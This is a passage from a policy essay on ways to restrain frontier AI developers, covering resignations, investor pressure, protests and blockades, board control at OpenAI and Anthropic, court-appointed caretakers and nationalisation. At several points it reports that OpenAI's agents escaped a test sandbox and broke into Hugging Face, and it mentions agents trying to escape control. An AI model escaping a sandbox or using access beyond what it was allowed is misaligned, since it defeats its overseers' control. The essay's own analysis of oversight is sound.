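The letter was unlikely to backfire, because the safety staff stayed in their jobs and the request also covered rival companies. But companies could also ignore it with little consequence. By September both Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace. The letter may have helped, but the Hugging Face break-in became public in the same month, and nobody can tell how much each influenced them.

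Staff can also protest, resign or threaten to leave. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but the project continued with other contractors, including Palantir. Staff don't always use this power to make a company more cautious. In 2023 OpenAI employees' threat to leave helped restore Altman as chief executive.

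Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 attracted particular attention. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he said the developers were racing toward self-improving systems and "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his departure in *The Atlantic*. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he thinks is no longer safe. He wants several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was already tightening its security and monitoring.

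The two departures affected different kinds of work. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so Anthropic lost someone who helped make its models more capable. Robinson helped carry out a continuing duty to inform the public about models and their risks. If enough people like him leave, a developer may lose the staff who perform its safety duties, even without action by a regulator.

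In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave a declining organisation, so it loses those most likely to press for improvement. Unlike Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads the team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, chose to stay in his job. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Staying is defensible if he can change what the company does, but every worried employee can use the same argument to justify continuing to build AI.

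Suppose a tenth of Larkfield's researchers resign, which cuts the expected harm from its new activity from 10 to 9. If 60% of the lost work moves to equally dangerous rivals, total expected harm falls by only 0.4. If enough security staff also leave to raise the expected harm from existing systems by 0.5, the resignations increase the total by 0.1. But if the researchers leave the industry altogether, the total falls by 0.5 even with the weaker security.

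The effect of a resignation depends heavily on where the employee goes next. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher who resigns in protest can start at a rival the following week. A former safety employee could instead join an outside evaluator or a regulator, which would need people with this experience to run a caretaker team. Confidentiality agreements would still limit what she could tell her new employer.

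Often the best choice for staff is to refuse only part of the job. A group of engineers could decline to start a training run they consider unsafe but continue to guard the weights and answer alerts. That would slow the dangerous work without weakening the protection of existing systems. Larkfield might dismiss them, but it would then have to explain to a regulator who had taken over guarding the weights.

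Workers outside the industry might have more political power than the developers' own staff. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that rapid job losses could unite labour movements across borders behind a ban on frontier research. Unemployment is harder to dismiss than an AI accident, which companies can describe as a fault they have fixed. But Sterri and Skjelbred think the movement may need automation to be fast and painful, and they consider supporting policies that speed it up. They concede that this is ethically dubious and could increase misuse or produce an authoritarian backlash. It is also a poor way to treat the workers whose support the plan requires, and the plan would probably collapse if the workers found out. Unions can campaign for a ban without anyone trying to speed up job losses.

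### Investors

Investors who refuse to buy shares affect a company most directly when it is raising money. A shareholder who sells later passes her shares to someone else, which affects the company only if the sale lowers the share price enough to make the next fundraising round harder or to reduce the value of shares paid to staff.

Anthropic's stock-market listing on November 19, 2026 was therefore a rare opportunity. Beforehand, an opinion article on Common Dreams called on Congress to postpone share offerings by all frontier developers until it had created a licensing system. The article mainly argued that the state limits shareholders' liability on the assumption that insurance or regulation will deal with the harm a company does to others, but no fund could cover a catastrophe on the scale mentioned in Anthropic's prospectus.

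The second argument is about timing. According to the article, Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it could not cancel. Once pension funds hold the shares, millions of households also have a financial reason to oppose a pause.

The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous. The article proposed that the agency delay Anthropic's offering until the company disclosed who would bear the cost of a catastrophe and whether its computing contracts let it pause for safety without penalty. Congress could go further by requiring companies to hold a licence before they list, with a power to pause training that no contract could override.

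The offering went ahead, and NPR reports that Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78. The shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to NPR, which receives financial support from Anthropic. The sale raised $81 billion, including shares sold by the founders, the largest amount in history. The private sale added $26 billion.

Some people refused. An open letter that week urged the public to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", The Wall Street Journal reports, and Coxon spoke at a protest outside the company's headquarters. But other buyers took the shares that objectors left. Even if refusals had pushed the price down to $70, the company would still have raised about $67 billion from its own shares, instead of $79 billion. To make a real difference, safety-minded investors would have to be very numerous or persuade a few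 of the largest funds.

Withholding capital could still put powerful pressure on developers, because they spend far more than they earn. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that developers must keep launching products to persuade investors that further spending will be profitable, or they will lose funding. The Wall Street Journal puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $900 billion, equal to almost 28 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. The company expects its revenue to grow quickly, but it clearly depends on investors' continued confidence.

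Cutting off money after a developer has signed such contracts could backfire. If Anthropic cannot cancel 80% of $518 billion, it would still owe roughly $414 billion after losing funding. It would have to find savings elsewhere, and safety staff are easier to cut than a computing contract. Investors would do better to demand pause clauses before the contracts are signed. They could also make new money conditional on outside audits, which would give the company a reason to improve its security rather than just depriving it of funds.

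A wider loss of confidence would affect many developers at once. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy index, had fallen more than 11% between early October and the listing, partly because investors feared an AI bubble. A fall like this might slow companies that rely on outside money, but Google and Microsoft could pay for much of their work from other profits and gain an advantage.

Amodei gave investors the opposite advice. Bond (2026), in *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading*, quotes him repeating his claim that rivals will imitate a careful company if it also succeeds, which he calls a "race to the top". On this view, buying the shares helps safety. That would be true if investors rewarded Anthropic for being careful, but most probably bought because they expected its revenue to keep growing. Amodei also said the company wouldn't bend to business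 pressure. That is reassuring if shareholders want faster releases, but the company could also resist shareholders who want a pause.

### One developer or all of them

In September 2026 the AI researcher Gary Marcus published *Pause OpenAI, now*, which targets a single company. The rules proposed in the Common Dreams article, by contrast, would apply to every frontier developer, including companies that are already publicly traded, such as Alphabet and Meta. One reason is that a government able to single out a developer could use that power to extract favours, including unrestricted military access to its models.

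There is a good case for Marcus's approach. OpenAI's staff missed earlier warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If every developer faces the same pause regardless of its record, none gains by being careful. A campaign against one company can also make a more precise demand than a campaign against five.

A pause at OpenAI alone would send some of its work to rivals that have had similar incidents. According to the article, collective problems need agreements backed by law, monitoring and enforcement. This is a strong reason to have common rules, but those rules can affect companies differently. If a law requires secure test environments and only OpenAI fails an inspection, stopping only OpenAI's tests still applies the same rule to every company.

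Private people have even more freedom to be selective. A user may reasonably boycott a developer with a bad record without boycotting the rest, as long as she doesn't switch to one with a worse record.

### Protest, hunger strikes and a blockade

Protesters usually have no business or labour to withdraw, but they can withhold approval and make an issue harder for officials to ignore. Bond reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, activists outside its headquarters chanted for the company not to accelerate and to "ask the state to regulate". Police arrested a few people there and in New York. Lawful protest of this kind needs no special justification, and it doesn't shift work elsewhere because it doesn't stop any.

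A hunger strike puts more pressure on its target's conscience, but it endangers the striker. In 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an activist with the group Stop AI, refused food outside Anthropic's offices and demanded that Amodei meet him and call for an end to AI development. He ended the strike after 30 days without a response, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Amodei had no obligation to meet him, but a company that asks the public to trust its judgement could have sent someone to talk to him for an hour.

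Stop AI has also used blockades. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* describes the one that led to a trial. On February 22, 2025, members chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the public sidewalk a few feet away, but they refused to move, and officers cut the chain.

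One of them, a retired teacher named Wynd Kaufmyn, faced four misdemeanour charges and relied on the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. California's standard jury instruction requires a defendant to show that she acted in an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, reasonably believed her act was necessary, and did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided. Her lawyer subpoenaed Altman to testify, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her.

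The jury rejected the defence and convicted Kaufmyn on every count. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, her lawyer said that the judge then dismissed the business-interference charge because of free-speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, and she was due to serve seven. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

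Juries don't explain their verdicts, so this one doesn't show that the jurors thought AI was safe. They could have accepted everything Russell said about the danger and still concluded that the protesters could have used the sidewalk. The blockade also had no prospect of preventing the harm, because it took place on a Saturday and locking an office door doesn't stop a training run on computers elsewhere. Judged by the test for a halt, it didn't reduce the danger from new models, and it could have made things worse if it had kept security staff out during an emergency.

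### Breaking the law when legal routes exist

Kaufmyn's action is better understood as civil disobedience than as an attempt to stop OpenAI directly. The philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law that aims to change laws or policies. He thought it could be justified against a clear and serious injustice after normal appeals had failed. People who accept the legal penalty, as Kaufmyn did, show that they respect the law in general.

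The argument in favour is that the legal routes work too slowly. Federal bills to stop dangerous AI systems have stalled, a private plaintiff may have no standing to sue over a danger to everyone, and a catastrophe could be irreversible. David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports Stop AI, says the companies "have put a gun to all of our heads". If he is right, getting the public's attention is well worth seven days in jail and a few hours' inconvenience to an office.

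Critics can answer that slow routes are still open. Since the blockade, voters have elected a new Congress, and ten states have sued OpenAI. People who lose an argument in elections or in court may simply have failed to persuade others. If sincere fear entitled them to close an office, it would also entitle people who sincerely believe that delaying AI will cause deaths to close a regulator's office.

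These objections make civil disobedience hard to justify, but they don't rule it out entirely. A brief sit-in that leaves exits clear and is meant to inform people of something they don't know is much easier to defend than repeated blockades meant to make a business give in. In February 2025 there were fewer legal routes to try than there are now, but there was also much less evidence, since the Hugging Face break-in didn't happen until 17 months later.

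The blockade attracted little attention. Only Gazetteer SF came to the group's pre-trial press conference in response to its emailed press release. Kaufmyn's jailing, however, made international news. She has since turned to City Hall, where Stop AI now demonstrates because, she says, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

### Violence against people

Some people might think the stakes justify going further. If Hubinger's estimate is right, a 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and almost any attack can look proportionate compared with that.

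The calculation is wrong because it counts the whole danger instead of the part an attack would remove. Killing a researcher leaves the weights, the chips and the rival companies in place, and somebody else takes over her work. The surviving staff would probably become more secretive, and officials might treat peaceful critics as a threat. If the victim worked on security, the attack would weaken the protection of existing systems. Such an attack therefore has no reasonable prospect of success, even for someone who accepts the 10% figure.

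Violence against a developer's staff also fails the conditions of necessity and rightful authority. Suárez and Locke allowed private people to use deadly force against someone who was trying to kill them, when no law could act in time. An engineer at her desk is not such an attacker. Any danger she contributes to comes from the work of thousands of people, and public bodies could stop that work without hurting any of them.

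Stop AI describes its methods as nonviolent. In late 2025, San Francisco police warned that one of the group's members might be a violent threat to OpenAI, and he disappeared. At a press conference before her trial, Kaufmyn asked him on camera to get in touch.

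## Replacing the directors or the operator

Boycotts, resignations and most lawsuits leave the same people running the developer. Replacing the directors is the mildest way to put others in charge, because the company keeps its model weights, machines and contracts, and the staff can stay. OpenAI's board had the legal power to replace its chief executive in 2023, but its attempt failed within a week.

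### How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and lost

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that built and sold its models. The directors owed their loyalty to the mission of making very capable AI benefit all of humanity, not to investors. On November 17, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive and from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

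The company turned against the directors over the weekend. Mira Murati, whom the board had named interim chief executive, joined the effort to bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and the supplier of its computing power, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer. Besides loyalty, many had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Altman was back after five days of pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

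The employees' letter accused the directors of saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true of a company too dangerous to exist. But the work would have continued at Microsoft without becoming any safer, because OpenAI's researchers would have taken their knowledge there. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, and its directors had no such mission.

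The episode is weaker evidence about safety than it first appears. A law firm's review, finished in 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. Nobody knows how the staff would have reacted to published proof of a dangerous breach. The directors were clearly unprepared. They had no successor the staff accepted, no promise from Microsoft to keep supplying computing power, and no explanation ready for the people whose cooperation they needed.

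### The agreements with California and Delaware

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's later restructuring to this crisis. The company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside investors' returns. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, because they supervise the charity that controlled the business. In October 2025, both let the plan go ahead with conditions.

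The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them. It holds both powers through a special class of shares, and its own board decides whether to give those shares up. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to losing its power of appointment. He can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. But the memorandum doesn't let him appoint or dismiss a director himself.

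On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a right of approval over the company's actions here. It can require precautions, up to halting a model's release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Fortune (2025) reports that he may still attend all the company's board meetings and see the information its directors get about AI safety.

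These powers apply more clearly to a dangerous product launch than to the July incident. The memorandum explicitly lets the committee halt releases, but OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. The committee also oversees safety during development, so it could probably have demanded a better sandbox or an end to the test, but only if someone had told it about the warnings in May and June. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had urged the attorneys general to block the restructuring, says the public still doesn't know whether anyone did.

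Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its authority. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. He said its requests for more data had also held up releases at other times, and that the company had not resisted. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the critic Robert Weissman had called the Foundation's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony partly answers that criticism. But OpenAI hasn't published which models the committee delayed or why, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays prevented anything serious.

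The power to replace directors looks much weaker in practice. When the restructuring took effect, the two boards were identical except for Kolter. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that this largely undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire (quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*). The agreements required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only the Foundation, a condition also included in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

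Only two of the 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company. Dismissing the company's directors over a safety failure would take a majority of six votes, so those two would need four more from people who sit on the company's board and would be judging their own conduct. The two bankers who joined in July sit on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

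The committee also seems short of staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, although it had hired people to give away money. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that ensures safety. The coalition is an opponent and had only public information, so it may have missed some staff. Still, a few part-time directors could hardly have read the July agents' 70,000 messages themselves.

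### Anthropic's trust after the share offering

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees aren't on the company's board, holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share pays nothing, an arrangement Anthropic says is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company so that they can balance the public's interests against stockholders'.

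NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can remove the directors they elect but cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To replace him, they would have to persuade their four directors to do it or elect four who would. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that the trustees also have no say in daily management or strategy. The trust therefore has no power like the OpenAI committee's to stop a release. Its advantage is independence, since none of the four trustees serving in October was also a director.

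A vacant seat can weaken the trust's influence over the board. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October, and the rules then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties. If the board had split three to three over a dangerous training run, Amodei would have decided.

The other main source of power is a single share, owned by a company that the seven founders control together. It carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this voting power lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that the board will later divide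 into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies have used to slow hostile takeovers. Staggered terms would also slow a well-meaning attempt to replace the directors.

It is unclear whether the founders can overrule the trust. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they can if the employees join them. Before the offering, loops found no provision for this in the certificate of incorporation then in force, and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published. If thezvi is right, Anthropic's employees could decide a confrontation between the trust and the founders, much as OpenAI's employees did in the confrontation there.

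The trustees also need to be able to recognise a safety failure. Lichtenberg lists trustees who include a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They are distinguished people and can hire advisers, but thezvi reasonably describes the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. The 2025 agreements don't bind Anthropic, and public shareholders can't outvote either the trust or the founders. An outsider who wants new directors there must persuade the trustees or change the law.

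### Putting someone else in charge of the models

New directors may not be enough if managers hide records from them or staff ignore their instructions. The state might then need a new operator, and it could install one in four ways.

A court can appoint a receiver to control property or run an organisation and report to the judge. Receivers usually protect creditors, but they can also protect lives. In 2005 a federal judge found that an inmate was dying needlessly every six or seven days in California's prisons, and the next year a receiver took over the prisons' medical care. Care improved enough that the receiver began handing prisons back to the state in 2015. But a temporary arrangement can last a long time, and the receivership was still running in 2025.

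A special administrator does a similar job under a statute written for one industry. Britain's laws for energy and water companies require the administrator to keep the service running rather than simply raise money for creditors. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, administrators ran it for about a year until a competitor took over its customers. A statute for AI could make guarding the model weights the administrator's first duty, ahead of customers' convenience.

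A forced sale, which gives the models to a private buyer, is slow. The 2024 US law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business took almost two years to produce a deal. The companies best able to run a frontier model are other frontier developers, so a sale would probably also give the failed company's models, chips and researchers to a rival, leaving fewer companies with more power.

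The last route is public ownership, in which the state buys or takes the company. Unlike a receiver or administrator, the state would have no obvious date for giving it back.

A court can limit a receiver to one part of a business. Suppose Larkfield secretly restarts the cluster the regulator ordered it to stop. A judge could put a receiver in control of only the model weights. The receiver would hold the access keys, bring in an outside security team and keep Larkfield's own security staff on the payroll, while the directors continued to sell the older models to hospitals. This interferes much less than taking over the company, and it deals directly with the breach.

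### What has to pass to a caretaker

A caretaker with a court order still needs the passwords to guard anything. The table lists what it needs so that the continuing duties are still met after the change.

| What must pass across | Why the caretaker needs it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | To know how many copies exist, lock them away and repair the model | An old copy stays on a machine that nobody listed |
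| Computing power | To run the monitoring and filters, and to test repairs | A cloud company closes the account after a missed payment |
| Access keys | To control servers, backups and customer accounts | A former administrator keeps a way in, or a hurried change locks out the security team |
| Logs and records | To investigate earlier incidents and recognise new ones | Staff delete them, or an automatic timer does |
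| Staff | To interpret alerts and explain undocumented systems | They resign, or stay and do as little as possible |
| Contracts | To keep hosts, security suppliers and insurers working | A clause lets the other party leave when control changes |

The caretaker should take control of the access keys first. An administrator who objects to the takeover could copy the weights or erase the logs within hours, so a court may have to grant that control before it notifies the company. But replacing every key at once may shut down automatic monitoring that relies on the old ones. A safer method is to block copying and deletion immediately, then replace the keys one system at a time while Larkfield's engineers watch for failures.

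Surprise makes it harder for the caretaker to prepare, because it can't interview staff who don't know it is coming. Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, could fill part of this gap by briefing the caretaker on its first day. But they would be a poor choice as caretaker, because a developer that expects its evaluators to replace it will tell them less, and the evaluators would have an interest in finding that it had failed.

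A caretaker needs some of the developer's contracts, but they can also be a burden. The Tech Portal reports that $69.8 billion of Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, falls due within 12 months. Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A caretaker could therefore have met the first year's commitments even if the company sold nothing, but it could not have paid salaries and later bills indefinitely. The caretaker of a developer with less cash might have to choose between paying for idle chips and paying guards. The law that creates the caretaker should let it suspend contracts for new training and keep the ones that protect existing models.

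That law must also specify who owes the safety duties after the handover, because the definitions in the California and New York statutes might not cover a caretaker.

### If the staff refuse to stay

American courts don't order employees to keep working, and an engineer forced to guard model weights would be a security risk anyway. In 2023, about nine in ten OpenAI employees threatened to leave over Sam Altman's removal as CEO, so a caretaker has to expect many employees to refuse to stay.

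The caretaker doesn't need to keep nine in ten employees, however. Suppose Larkfield has 2,000 employees, of whom 60 secure its weights and monitor its models. If the caretaker stops all new training and takes the riskiest model offline, it might manage with 40 of the 60. Paying those 40 an extra $250,000 each to stay for six months would cost $10 million, which is little compared with the price of a frontier training run. The caretaker could promise the bonus in its first hour, along with legal protection for anyone who reports what went wrong.

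A caretaker may find it harder to buy the staff's loyalty than their labour. Staff who own shares lose money if the takeover frightens investors, and Anthropic's employees had only just become able to sell some of theirs. The caretaker could guarantee the value of the shares held by the few people it needs. It would also have to explain its reasons to them, because OpenAI's board stayed silent and could not win over its staff. The engineers who guard the model weights may care about safety more than anyone else in the company, and published evidence of a serious breach could persuade them.

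If all 60 left, the caretaker would have to shut more down. It could disconnect the machines, move the weights to offline storage under the control of several people and stop serving the models. Customers would lose the service, but nobody would need to monitor live requests. Unfinished repairs and investigations would suffer most, because outsiders would need months to learn what the staff knew. The harm from existing systems, *M* in the harm test, therefore depends heavily on whether someone wrote that knowledge down beforehand.

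### TEPCO under state control

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down in March 2011. Under a plan that Japan's government approved in May 2012, a public fund put ¥1 trillion into the company and received just over half of the voting rights. A new chairman and president took over. TEPCO remained the licensed operator, responsible for compensating the victims and dismantling the plant, so the dangerous work stayed with the people who knew the site.

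The results were mixed. By the end of 2014, workers had removed all 1,535 fuel assemblies from the pool above the damaged fourth reactor, which greatly reduced one of the worst remaining dangers. But in August 2013 about 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water leaked from a tank. In 2021 Japan's nuclear regulator barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant because an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room and intruder detectors were broken. The ban lasted more than two and a half years.

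The improvements are hard to attribute to state control, since public money might have paid for the same work under the old owners. The security failures are better evidence of its effects. Nearly nine years of majority public ownership had not produced reliable guards and working alarms, both of which a caretaker for model weights would need.

The comparison with AI fails because melted fuel stays where it is and takes decades to remove, whereas somebody can copy a model in an afternoon. TEPCO also needed the state's money to survive, so it could hardly refuse the state's terms, but Anthropic or OpenAI could fight them in court.

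### California's successor for PG&E

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies power to much of northern and central California. Its equipment started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company went into bankruptcy in January 2019. In 2020, as it prepared to leave bankruptcy, the state utilities commission set up six stages of increasing control over it. The stages begin with extra reporting, move through an independent monitor, a restructuring officer and a receiver, and end with the loss of its licence to operate. If the company reaches the end of the process, a state law, SB 350, lets the governor create a nonprofit public benefit corporation, Golden State Energy, to take over its business.

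Nobody has used the successor, so there is no evidence of how safely it would run the grid. The commission did use the first stage in April 2021, when it required extra reporting from PG&E because less than 5% of the company's enhanced tree clearing the year before had been on its 20 most dangerous lines. Three months later a tree touched a PG&E line and started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. The commission released the company from the first stage at the end of 2022. PG&E has reported fewer fires since then, but it also began cutting power within a fraction of a second when something touches a line, so it is unclear how much the commission's pressure contributed.

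The company had replaced most of its board twice, in 2019 and 2020, before the Dixie Fire. Better management can take years to improve the work that protects people, such as trimming trees.

California's main contribution was to choose a successor to PG&E before it needed one. This makes the threat of replacement more believable, because the state can remove PG&E without cutting off power to millions of people. An AI law could also name a successor in advance, but it couldn't safely copy all six stages of California's process. Power lines stay in place and keep their value while a commission deliberates, but an AI developer's researchers can leave, its model weights can leak and its customers can switch to a competitor before the commission finishes the second stage.

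### A new contractor at Los Alamos

The University of California had run the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos for the US government since 1943. After a series of security and safety lapses, the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition. In June 2006 a new company took over. The University of California was one of its partners, and the others, including the engineering firm Bechtel, brought industrial experience. Most employees kept their jobs under the new employer, so the laboratory retained the people who understood the weapons.

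Four months later, police searching a trailer home for drugs found classified documents from the laboratory. A worker had taken them home, apparently before the new company could have changed much. The later failures are harder to excuse. In 2013 the laboratory's director paused work in its main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental chain reaction. In 2014 a drum of waste that the laboratory had packed with the wrong absorbent material burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, closing it for almost three years. In 2018 the department chose another contractor, in which the University of California was again a partner.

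This is fairly strong evidence that a change of operator isn't enough, because official investigators examined the failures, and the site and most of the staff stayed the same. It doesn't prove that safety got worse. New managers and closer inspection may have revealed more problems, and nobody knows what the university would have done on its own.

The handover went smoothly because the government already owned the land, the weapons, the computers and the records, and only the contractor changed. A frontier AI developer owns its equivalents of these, except for some rented computers. To change AI operators as easily, a state would first have to own the model weights or pass a law giving it control of them in an emergency.

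### Plans for failing banks

Since 2010, American law has required the largest banks to write plans for their own failure. The plans identify the services that must continue, the staff and computer systems those services need, and how the bank could be sold or wound down without a public rescue. Regulators can reject a weak plan, and in April 2016 they rejected plans from five of the country's largest banks. Rules also limit when a failing bank's trading partners may cancel their contracts.

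The closest thing to a caretaker for an AI developer is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which takes over failed banks. It seized Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and by Monday it had opened a temporary bank that it controlled. It offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay. Depositors got their money on Monday, but only because the government also protected deposits above the insurance limit.

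That is good evidence that a prepared public body can take over an organisation in a weekend and keep essential work going. The evidence that written plans help is weaker. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first plan only three months before it failed, and the agency relied more on its experience with hundreds of earlier failures. When Credit Suisse collapsed the same month, the Swiss authorities had a resolution plan ready but arranged a sale to its rival UBS instead. Officials may abandon a plan in a crisis if they fear that using it would cause wider damage.

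Banking also has advantages that AI lacks. A regulator can see from a bank's accounts when it is close to failing, but there is no agreed measure of an AI developer's safety. The deposit agency has money, trained staff and legal powers, while no AI agency has comparable experience. An AI caretaker might also have to contain agents that are already trying to escape, a problem that a bank's caretaker doesn't face.

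The plan is worth copying even if officials don't follow it exactly. Preparing one forces a developer to list every copy of its weights, name the staff it can't do without and find the contracts that would end just when they were needed. A regulator could then test the plan with an unannounced drill, in which an outside team has one weekend to take control of a single model.

### Nationalising AI companies

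The strongest argument for nationalisation is that a few people at private companies are making decisions that could endanger everyone, and voters can't remove them. A public operator also wouldn't need to rush releases to satisfy investors. If the state took over every American developer, it could stop the domestic race directly, and work could no longer move from one company to another.

A second argument concerns theft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would end up leading the most advanced AI work, partly because start-ups can't protect their weights from foreign intelligence agencies. Governments are better equipped to vet staff and hunt spies, but they can lose dangerous software too. In 2017 criminals and hostile states attacked computers around the world with hacking tools that had leaked from America's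 National Security Agency.

The main argument against government ownership comes from the events of 2026. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons and take the dispute to court. If the government had owned it, an official could have removed the company's limits on those uses with a memo. Although people who think elected leaders should make such choices may welcome this, the same official would then control a powerful tool for watching the voters who are supposed to hold him to account.

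A government takeover would also be expensive and could leave the company short of expertise. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's value at its offering price at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it has promised to issue. Ordinary federal salaries stop at around $200,000, well below what leading AI researchers earn, so many researchers would leave unless Congress made an exception to the pay limit. Buying shares on the market would not give the government control, because even if it owned every share sold to the public, it would have at most 49.9% of the ordinary vote and the trust would still choose most of the directors.

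In 2026, OpenAI made a far more modest proposal, suggesting that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% stake, according to Not For Private Gain. The coalition worries that OpenAI's stake might come from the Foundation's shares, in which case the charity would pay and the other investors would not. A larger problem is that the stakes would give regulators a financial reason to overlook safety failures. Five percent of Anthropic at its offering price is worth $55 billion, so if a safety halt cut the share price by a fifth, the government would lose $11 billion by ordering it. The public would gain a share of the profits but very little control over the companies.

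Full ownership makes this conflict worse, because the state would be inspecting itself. The United States has tried this with nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946, ran the weapons plants and later both promoted and licensed private reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing to a separate regulator, largely because critics didn't trust one agency to do both jobs. The new regulator had little authority over the weapons plants. It took an FBI raid in 1989 to expose environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a government-owned plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs.

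Private ownership doesn't guarantee honest regulation either, since companies can capture the officials who supervise them. But a regulator that answers to a different part of the government can act against a state-owned company. Japan created an independent nuclear regulator in September 2012, two months after the state took control of TEPCO, and the regulator later kept TEPCO's largest plant shut. A government that took over an AI developer would need at least the same separation, with a regulator that could stop the developer's models and a court that could hear from people the models endangered.

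## Partial halts that keep safety work running

Taking over a developer is drastic, and a regulator can often remove the danger by stopping only part of its work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their own work and continued the rest.

### What a regulator can stop

OpenAI already has separate safety rules for training and release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for one with "Critical" capability. A regulator has at least five options.

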